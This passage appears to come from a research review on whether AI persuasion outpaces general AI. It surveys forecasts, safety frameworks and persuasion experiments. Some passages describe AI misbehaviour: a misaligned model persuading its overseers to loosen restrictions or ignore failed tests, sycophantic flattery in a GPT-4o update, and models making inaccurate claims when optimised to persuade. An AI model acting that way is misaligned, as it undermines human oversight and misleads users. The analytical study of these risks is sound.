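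The result is nevertheless hard to reconcile with a strong version of Mitchell's argument. She had said that nobody knew how to give a machine infants' basic knowledge of space, objects and causes, or the ability to form abstractions from it. ARC Prize designed its games to require only this kind of basic knowledge. A system developed from GPT-3's method now does well on them, though the games take place in a simplified world.

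ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence about general ability than a persuasion experiment. The games were new to the model, whereas a model generating arguments about British policy can draw on the many arguments in its training data.

### From poker to reasoning models

Some of the recent progress traces back to narrow systems. In 2015, Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals. Noam Brown, a doctoral student there, noticed that the program acted almost instantly while the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands. Claudico had worked out its strategy in advance and mostly looked up what to do. Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, gave its successor, Libratus, the ability to search during play.

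Search is harder in poker than in chess because the players can't see each other's cards. The value of a bet depends on what opponents infer from it, and if a program bets only when its cards are strong, they will fold. So the program has to plan for all the hands it might be holding, including those it would bluff with. In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Brown later said that 20 seconds of search had improved the program's play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer would have.

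Brown then joined Meta and worked on Diplomacy, a board game of alliances that Marcus had said in 2018 was beyond AlphaZero's methods. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's system, Cicero, combined a fairly small language model with a planning program. The planner used the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, and searched for moves that would benefit Cicero and its partners. The language model then wrote messages consistent with those moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much.

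A program trained only by self-play develops habits that human allies don't understand, so Meta used records of about 40,000 human games to keep Cicero's planner close to the way people play. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero averaged 26% of the points, more than twice the average of its human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

Meta's researchers attributed Cicero's success to its combination of language and strategic reasoning. But Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) organised two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concluded that it won mainly through strategy and was weaker than people at deception and persuasion.

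Cicero was still a narrow system. When Brown moved to OpenAI in 2023, he wrote that his earlier methods had been specific to their games and that he hoped to find a general version. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer.

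Brown had seen in poker that extra computation at the moment of decision can improve performance as much as using a much larger model. That principle carried over to language, though the search algorithms mostly did not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that software could check, and the model learned to reason at greater length. The company also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but gave it up, because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game and it could not train a reliable way to score unfinished answers.

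Poker therefore contributed to general AI but was little use as a warning of it. Someone who watched Libratus win in 2017 could have learned that search was powerful, but not that general systems would need another seven years, and a language model with a completely different origin, to benefit from it.

Reasoning models may also have made abilities more uneven. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component captured 92% of the variance among models from the year after March 2023, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 includes many reasoning models and still has a strong general factor, so the actual change is probably smaller than the drop among those four models.

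## Forecasts that persuasion would come first, 2020 to 2026

Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a few researchers began to develop the causal reading, arguing that AI persuasion could do serious damage before general AI arrived. Those who developed it in the most detail were rather unsure of it.

### The forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI forecast *AI 2027*, wrote an essay in 2020 about what he called persuasion tools. These included chatbots, software that tests which version of a message works best, recommendation systems that select what people read, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and suggests what a human persuader should say next. He thought these tools could become powerful before general AI because persuasion doesn't require general intelligence and most of the tools already existed in a weak form. Software could also practise on millions of similar people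 and find arguments that no human persuader has enough conversations to discover, such as an odd one that works on nine out of ten people of a certain type.

He nevertheless expected slow progress. He thought defences would improve too, and that societies would become moderately worse at reasoning together. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Even a moderate decline worried him, because a society that reasons badly will also handle other dangers badly, including those from AI.

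The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes stated the forecast more exactly in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field. She described three kinds of system:

- **A highly competent persuader.** Someone who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like. About half the time, they come away trusting it more than their other sources for at least the next few days.
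- **A companion.** After some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with the AI, and it influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- **An assistant.** The AI is so reliable on everyday questions that about half of users also trust it on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news.

Barnes then estimated the chance that each would become technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 15% for the first and 30% for each of the other two, and called the numbers "very made-up". She put the danger from persuasive AI at roughly a tenth of that from misaligned AI in general.

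Barnes expected a gap mainly because persuasion is easier to train. A conversation lasts minutes or hours and shows a result soon afterwards, while a plan for running a company may take months to succeed or fail. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for five million hours of people's time. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and people could report their opinion after each one. This is far less practice than MuZero needed for each Atari game, but a language model starts with much of the skill already. A system trained this way would learn to change the answers people give right after a conversation, and Barnes acknowledges that those answers may not last or affect what people do.

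Two years later, Burtell and Woodside listed reasons why AI might persuade better or worse than people. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It never tires and has no reputation to protect. But it has no body or first-hand experience, so its review of a restaurant is less convincing than one by someone who has eaten there. People may also distrust it. Burtell and Woodside also pointed to AI companions that already held people's attention. According to a study by its makers, users of the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice averaged 23 turns per conversation, compared with nine when people text each other.

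The best-known forecast came in October 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have some very strange results. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which had 3.7 million views. Altman defined neither ability and gave no dates, so his forecast is hard to score. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 462* that there is definitive evidence that AI is now better than people at persuading by text. Superhuman persuasion has arrived if that is what Altman meant by it, but not if he meant an ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything.

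By October 2025 Altman was more concerned about unintended persuasion. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a public conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that most people who think about AI safety worry about criminals using AI or about an AI that deliberately seizes power. He found a third possibility scarier, in which models "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model, and the model keeps learning from them, it might slowly convince them of something without anyone choosing it. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

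Cowen's experience is not very strong evidence on this point, because students know that a professor is trying to teach them something. Altman was describing a small, unnoticed push on a very large number of people. He estimated that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week. He offered no evidence that such a drift had begun, and it would be hard to find any, because an experiment compares people who talked to the AI with people who didn't. If nearly everyone uses the same model, few people are left to compare them with.

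### The mechanisms, and which of them need general AI

The simplest danger is that societies get worse at judging what is true. People decide what to believe partly by looking at what others seem to believe, and Burtell and Woodside point out that governments already pay people to post as if they were ordinary citizens. AI makes such fake crowds much cheaper. In Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo admitted that he is vulnerable himself, because he reads Reddit comments to learn what the public thinks even though he knows that bots could have written them. AI can also keep a false belief alive by producing a plausible explanation for each fact that seems to contradict it. A program that writes fluent text and runs many accounts would be enough to do all this, even without general ability.

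Ideological capture takes more skill and much more time. Barnes observes that ideologies already compete, and that those that press their members to recruit tend to grow. Their growth is limited because parents pass on their views imperfectly and children meet other ideas. An AI tutor or companion could teach a doctrine exactly as its sponsors wanted and answer every doubt for years. Families might avoid all other AI systems for fear of manipulation, and try even harder to keep their children within the group. At the extreme, Barnes imagines isolated groups that can no longer cooperate, or an authoritarian state that never loses power. The AI would have to be good company and a competent teacher, but it would not need to plan or do most kinds of work. Because the process would take years, it could matter only if more powerful AI developed slowly.

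A third danger is that persuasive AI gives an advantage to whoever controls it. Burtell and Woodside expect power to move towards those with AI experts, money, personal data or fewer legal restrictions. A ban on commercial persuasion could help hostile governments and criminals, who would ignore it. Power could shift this way even if AI persuades no better than a person, as long as it costs less. General ability matters indirectly, because if the most persuasive systems are the best general models, the few companies that can afford to build those models will also control the most persuasive AI.

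Many safety researchers worry most that a misaligned system will influence the people who oversee it. It might persuade an engineer to loosen a restriction, or a manager to ignore a failed test. To do this on purpose, the system would need lasting goals, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to plan around particular people. Barnes uses similar abilities to mark the end of the period in which persuasion matters as a separate problem. She argues that once AI has them, manipulation is only one way it could gain power, and misalignment is the main problem. Persuasion alone would also not be enough for a complete takeover, because a system that could not run a power station would still need people to keep the power on, however persuasive it was.

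Influence can also arise by accident. Barnes predicted that if developers trained models on simple customer feedback, the models would learn to tell people what they wanted to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the update flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company partly blamed the weight it had given to users' thumbs-up ratings. This is probably the most clearly confirmed mechanism in these forecasts. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, but a subtler bias might have lasted much longer.

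### Whether people are too hard to fool

The main objection comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. The philosopher Robin McKenna summarises the reasoning in a draft paper, *Sophistry on Steroids?* Anyone who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so evolution has left us alert to signs that a speaker is dishonest or doesn't have our interests at heart. This would explain why advertising and propaganda usually have small effects, and why better technology might not make persuasion more effective, since the obstacle is the listener's wariness.

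Barnes takes this seriously and adds evidence for it. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Most of the propaganda studies she found reported shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share. The CIA's MKUltra programme, which sought to control minds with drugs and other techniques, had little success, although she suspects it was not very well run.

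But most of those attempts were short or impersonal, so the same evidence can be read differently. The propaganda studies often involved a few minutes of television a week. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more. A campaign can't assign a friend to every voter, but AI could bring it closer to doing so.

Vigilance also depends on judging the source, and an AI system may earn a favourable judgement honestly. Barnes's assistant earns trust by being right about trains and recipes, and people then extend that trust to economics, where they can't tell whether it is right. Some of the usual cues also stop working. When a stranger writes a careful 600-word answer to a question, the effort suggests that they care about getting it right, but a language model can produce such an answer with almost no effort.

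Mercier's theory is compatible with much of what AI persuaders do. He holds that people resist manipulation but change their minds when they hear good reasons. In the 2026 contest with elite debaters, the AI persuaded people mainly by supplying many checkable claims, a method that should work if he is right. His theory is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI can manipulate voters than to doubt that it can persuade them with arguments. It is less reassuring if the claims are false and nobody checks them.

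The evolutionary argument also implies roughly the opposite of the order Altman predicted. By Moravec's reasoning, machines should surpass us at mathematics, which natural selection hardly shaped us for, long before they surpass us at persuasion.

### Whether persuasive skill has a low ceiling

Some sceptics doubt that there is much skill in persuasion for a machine to acquire. Noughts and crosses leaves far less room for skill than chess, since any careful player can force a draw and a genius can do no better. On this view, persuasion is nearer to noughts and crosses than its reputation suggests. Famous politicians usually rise to power once, in circumstances that suit them, and don't repeat the feat elsewhere. Good salespeople succeed largely by making many attempts and finding people who already want to buy.

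These examples are more convincing for speeches than for conversations. A speech has to suit everyone who hears it, so there may be little to gain from improving it further, whereas a private conversation can address one person's beliefs and doubts. The limits of human politicians show what people can do with a few facts about their audience and very little time. Nobody knows how much a persuader with complete knowledge of each listener could achieve, because no human has been able to try it on millions of people.

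Even if the ceiling is low, a small advantage may matter. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that a tool that made a group's ideas spread 10% faster would be a big deal. Suppose the tool raises the number of new listeners by 10% each time people pass an idea on. After ten rounds, the idea reaches about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as many new people as it would have without the tool, and after twenty rounds about 6.7 times as many. This assumes that the idea doesn't run out of listeners and that rival groups have no such tool. If everyone had one, much of the advantage might cancel out, though the most aggressive ideas could still gain at the expense of the most accurate.

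A low ceiling on persuasion would make the causal reading less worrying, because even the best possible persuader could not do much. But it would also make it easier for AI to surpass people early, and doing so would be almost no evidence of general intelligence. Computers in the 1950s, for example, played noughts and crosses perfectly without being generally intelligent.

### Whether defences will keep up

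Propaganda may also have diminishing returns. A sceptical Astral Codex Ten post about a chatbot "propaganda apocalypse" notes that several well-known opponents of vaccines already write for different audiences. Once ten people have made the same argument in ten ways, another hundred versions may add little. This is a good objection to AI that writes articles, but a weaker one to AI that holds conversations, because it can answer a reader's unusual doubt instead of repeating the general case.

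People also learn to resist persuasion, and many of us now ignore online advertisements that might have fooled us when they were new. Kokotajlo replied that persuaders could start learning faster than their audiences. An old-fashioned propagandist waited months for unreliable signs of success, whereas software can measure the response to every message and adjust the next one.

Burtell and Woodside went through the available remedies and found problems with each:

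- **Prohibition.** Almost anything can persuade. The Thai government supports Thai restaurants abroad partly to improve opinions of Thailand. A ban broad enough to stop all AI persuasion would stop much of AI.
- **Labels.** People may still change their minds when they know they are talking to a machine.
- **Truthfulness.** Developers might train a system not to state falsehoods, but it could still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Preventing that is much harder.
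- **The law.** American regulators ignore harmless boasts such as "the best product ever", because customers recognise them as advertising. The same words may carry more weight from an assistant that a customer trusts.

All four are also hard to enforce once anyone can download a capable model. In 2023, renting the computers to run a model the size of GPT-3 already cost less than $20 an hour.

They conclude that no remedy is airtight. That is true, but a remedy can help without being airtight. Spam filters let some spam through, and e-mail is still usable. Barnes raises a more troubling possibility. If people let an AI filter decide what counts as manipulation, whoever trains the filter gains the power it was meant to keep from others.

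### A middle position

McKenna looks for a position between the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has warned of "hyper-persuasive" AI that would be much more effective than people, and sceptics who think AI will add little to existing mass persuasion. He considers Floridi's view alarmist because the experiments he reviews found AI about as persuasive as people, and sometimes somewhat more persuasive when it had personal information. But he thinks we should still worry, because anyone with the resources to build persuasive AI can easily deploy it on a huge scale.

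Equal skill might be enough because an AI can hold far more conversations than people can. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred changes a vote, whether a volunteer or an AI conducts it. A thousand volunteers who each hold 20 conversations would change 200 votes, while an AI that holds ten million conversations would change 100,000.

McKenna chooses a favourable case, in which the AI gives people genuine reasons and its owners believe what it argues. He still objects, because a few companies could dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when discussing public questions. Someone could have good reasons for all their opinions but have heard only the reasons that one company's model tends to give.

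The experiments McKenna reviews predate those in which AI beat elite debaters, so his estimate of AI's skill is now probably too low. This hardly affects his argument, which doesn't depend on a large advantage. The argument is weakest on reach, because it needs ten million conversations to take place and few people seek out a political argument with a chatbot. Low cost alone also doesn't concentrate power, since opponents can buy the same service. McKenna's concern is strongest where people already talk to one company's assistant every day for other reasons, which is close to what Altman described to Cowen.

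### How the 2021 scenario turned out

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how he thought AI might develop. It appeared more than a year before ChatGPT and has a reputation for accuracy. Persuasion plays a large part in its accounts of 2024 and 2026, so it offers a rare chance to test the causal reading against predictions recorded in advance.

| What the scenario described | What seems to have happened | Score |
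|---|---|---|
| By 2024, Russia and others use language models to produce much more propaganda, which boosts much of the political content Americans read | Several governments used the models, but there is little sign of influence on that scale | Partly right |
| By 2024, political campaigns often train models on polls that show which content shifts opinion | Campaigns tested messages, but training models in this way does not seem to have become common | Mostly wrong |
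| By 2024, developers reward chatbots for moving users towards "better" views | No whistleblower has reported it, and Kokotajlo doubts that it is happening | Probably wrong |
| By 2026, countries have a patchwork of poorly enforced rules on AI propaganda | Rules differ widely between countries and American states, and many cover only some uses | Mostly right |
| By 2026, the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin | Political groups have some networks of their own, but Western users of all opinions still share the largest platforms | Mostly wrong |
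| By 2026, this environment has paralysed Western governments | Politics is highly polarised, but nobody has shown that AI caused it | Untestable |

Kokotajlo largely agrees. He told Collier that he "basically missed" on propaganda, which happened but less than he had feared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the scenario extravagantly but also lists the rise of AI propaganda among the few things the scenario got wrong.

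He is less sure why he was wrong. He used to blame slow adoption by governments and campaigns, but he now doubts that explanation. He suspects that he extrapolated from 2021, when several technology companies openly used their moderation rules to influence debate. That became unfashionable, and some of the companies changed sides. Training a chatbot to shift opinions was also technically difficult, because a developer has to measure whether each user's opinion has shifted, and a company that sees only the chat has no easy way to do so. Collier adds that developers have found it surprisingly difficult to give a model a reliable political slant, because models tend to reflect the texts they learned from.

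Kokotajlo also allows that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, since those who run bot networks don't publish their results. This is possible, but it isn't a reason to score the prediction higher, because an outcome nobody can see doesn't support it.

The scenario's other predictions were much more accurate. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely right. The share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, but had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that developers would have models write notes to themselves and work for longer before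 answering. Using the same method, he was much less successful at predicting the use and reach of persuasive AI, and the case for the causal reading depends on both.

### Persuasion as an official warning sign

Meanwhile, companies and regulators had to decide whether to watch for persuasion at all. In *Artificial Canaries*, named after the birds that warned miners of bad air, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone had already proposed a way to choose what to watch for. Experts draw diagrams with an arrow from each advance to whatever it makes possible. A good canary is an advance with many arrows leading out of it, because its arrival brings several others closer. In the paper's diagram for human-level AI, one candidate was flexible memory, the ability to store information and use it in new situations.

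Their other example was voter manipulation, which is the outcome the arrows lead to. The canaries are the advances in language technology that would make it easier. Persuasion would be a poor canary for general AI by this method, because few other abilities depend on it. The official frameworks that followed also treat persuasion as a danger in itself, and none uses it to judge how close general AI is.

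OpenAI was the first large developer to set formal levels for persuasive ability. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models' ability to act autonomously. A model rated medium could write as persuasively as a typical article or advertisement. One rated high could match people and organisations that change national opinion, such as politicians or intelligence services. One rated critical could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release any model that still rated high after safeguards, and to stop developing any that still rated critical.

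OpenAI's persuasion risk levels were far apart. Models had already reached medium, the rating GPT-4o received in 2024. If Mercier is right about human vigilance, no model will ever reach critical. High was the only level that could have served as a warning. To assign that rating, OpenAI would have had to compare a chatbot's performance in a test with a politician's effect on a country, which depends mostly on the audience.

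In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the company's new criteria. The framework would now cover only severe harms, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also said that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The decision is weak evidence of how persuasive OpenAI thought its models were, because it follows from how the company defined severe harm. A country may slowly lose its ability to argue sensibly without any measurable casualties or financial damage.

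Google DeepMind moved in the other direction five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches its threshold for this risk if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It described its approach as exploratory and expected this kind of misuse to develop slowly enough for society's existing defences to help. In November 2025 it reported that its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the threshold.

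The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially over long conversations in which people can't tell that this is happening. It follows the EU's AI Act, which counts damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole among the systemic risks of AI, so a corrupted election would qualify even without any deaths.

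Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026. OpenAI had promised European regulators that it would assess the risk of persuasion, but by October 2026 it did not appear to have restored persuasion to its own framework, which is its main safety policy.

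## Experiments on how well AI persuades, 2023 to 2026

While companies and regulators were deciding whether to count persuasion among AI's dangers, researchers were working out how to measure it. In their experiments, AI went from persuading about as well as ordinary people to beating champion debaters within about three years.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant reads a statement on an issue such as taxes or immigration and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a persuader or to a control conversation on a nonpolitical topic. Afterwards they rate the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

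Suppose both groups start at 45, the first finishes at 58 and the second, the control group, at 47. The effect is 11 points, not 13, because ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, as they did in the control group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that another difference between the groups explains the gap. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's first rating, since someone who starts at 80 will probably finish high regardless.

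An average effect doesn't show whether many people changed their views a little or a few changed them a lot. An 11-point effect could mean that everyone moved 11 points, or that one person in five moved 55 points and the rest didn't move.

A more serious weakness is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and change their second rating to please them. The control conversation doesn't solve this problem, because nobody in it is pushing an opinion. But this problem matters less when researchers compare two persuaders, because participants have much the same reason to be polite to both. In the 2026 contest with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

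### Parity with ordinary people

Early studies often asked people how convincing they found an AI's messages, which isn't the same as measuring whether the messages changed their minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* made this distinction and tested directly whether attitudes changed. The AI's messages shifted opinion on policies about as much as messages by ordinary people did.

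In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024; revised journal version 2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate live with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received a few personal details about the participant, such as age and political leaning. With those details, GPT-4 had about 80% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. Without them, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

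The human persuaders in such experiments had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid them for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, a persuader tried to steer them by chat towards one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a paid human. Claude's lead was about 3 percentage points when it argued for the correct answer and 10 when it argued for the wrong one.

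These percentages don't measure persuasive effects in the sense above, because many quiz takers would have picked the same answer unaided. Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think quiz takers became warier once they noticed that Claude was unreliable.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found AI less persuasive than people, and attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in context. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor turning it into a conversation clearly beat a single generic message. If that were generally true, a better model would have little room to be more persuasive.

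### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had enough participants to separate these influences. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges without losing their basic pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

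AI conversations persuaded people much more than single messages did. In the version accepted by the journal, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. These findings contradict those of Argyle and colleagues, and the size of the later study is a reason to prefer its findings.

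The team then varied the model, its training and its instructions:

| What changed | Comparison | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ten times as much computation in the original training | 1.6 points |
| The developer's own post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Post-training for persuasion | Open models, with and without a second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 points |
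| Prompting | An instruction to use facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The relation with scale is logarithmic:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more computation)

Ten times the computation therefore adds 1.6 points and a hundred times adds 3.2. The relation was clearest among open models that the team had post-trained identically, where each tenfold increase added 1.8 points. The team found no reliable relation among commercial models, whose developers post-train them in different and secret ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, though both are thought to be much larger. By the formula, matching the 3.5-point gain between the two versions of GPT-4o through scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation.

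The team tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations so far, which had almost no effect. The second used a reward model, a separate model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This helped the open models considerably but added only about 0.6 points for commercial ones, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

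Of the eight instructions, the one to supply information worked best. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judging) both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, though they have a good reputation among campaigners. Newer models may not all respond the same way, since some evidence suggests that the instruction to supply information makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so.

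The small effect of personalisation is surprising, because many warnings about AI persuasion assume that it will exploit personal data. But the models knew only a participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. The result is good evidence that the kind of targeting a campaign could do with a voter file adds little, though it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that someone has confided in for years.

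### Whether a small model can match a large one

If a small model with modest general ability could be trained to persuade as well as a leading one, a high persuasion score would be weak evidence of general ability. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to showing this. When the reward model chose its replies, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

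The reward model was a specially trained version of GPT-4o, so a large model chose everything the participants read, even though a small model had drafted it. Imitation was the only persuasion training that changed the small model itself, and it gave no reliable gain. The small model and reward model together were also less persuasive than the best model in the study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which reached almost 12 points. It is still unclear whether a small model could do as well with a small reward model.

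The experiment still shows that a model can become more persuasive without improving at other tasks. Picking the most persuasive of a dozen drafts would not help it solve equations or fix software. Scaling up a model, by contrast, tends to improve most of its abilities, and it improved persuasion too. One therefore can't tell from a higher persuasion score whether a model's other abilities have also improved without knowing how the developer raised the score, and commercial developers seldom publish enough to establish that.

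### The cost in accuracy

The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 such claims across the 2025 conversations. Under the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all experimental conditions.

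A language model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

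This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good ones. When the team instructed one large open model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a fairly weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from all the conditions taken together, where inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect after the team accounted for the total number of claims.

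The team estimated that combining the best model, instruction and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Anyone trying to build the most persuasive system possible in 2025 would probably have made it rather dishonest without intending to.

### Candidates in three countries

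In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the *Science* paper, tested whether AI could change people's views of presidential candidates, which they may hold more firmly than views about rail fares. They asked American adults to rate Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then had them chat with an AI that argued for one of the two. One of the researchers, quoted by Science in Poland, said the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Some accounts put the second figure nearer 1.5. David Rand, another member of the team, told Scientific American that the result was "not a huge effect" but substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

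The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the average shift there was around ten points. One likely reason for the difference is that most Americans in 2024 had little left to learn about Trump.

In Canada the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the AI from using facts. This is stronger evidence that facts matter than a correlation would be, because the researchers controlled whether the AI used them. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* concludes from both 2025 papers that the models persuade less by psychological manipulation than by making many factual claims, a conclusion that fits Mercier's theory.

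The claims were not always accurate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai worry that persuasive AI will spread inaccuracies unevenly between political sides, even under instructions to be truthful, because models contain more information about some subjects than others. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign. They could be larger or smaller, since a warning puts people on their guard but a paid experiment also makes them pay attention.

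### The contest with experts

By the end of 2025, AI could persuade at least as well as ordinary people in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues next compared it with skilled persuaders. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were given the information instruction that had worked best in 2025.

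| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over three experiments. In their own experiment, the uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points, so coaching seems to have cut the gap by about a third.

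The team tried to make the human side strong. To find gifted amateurs, it ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how close they came to the AI's effect, and the best four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour. They did no better than the tournament's best amateurs, so fundraising experience did not obviously carry over to political argument by text.

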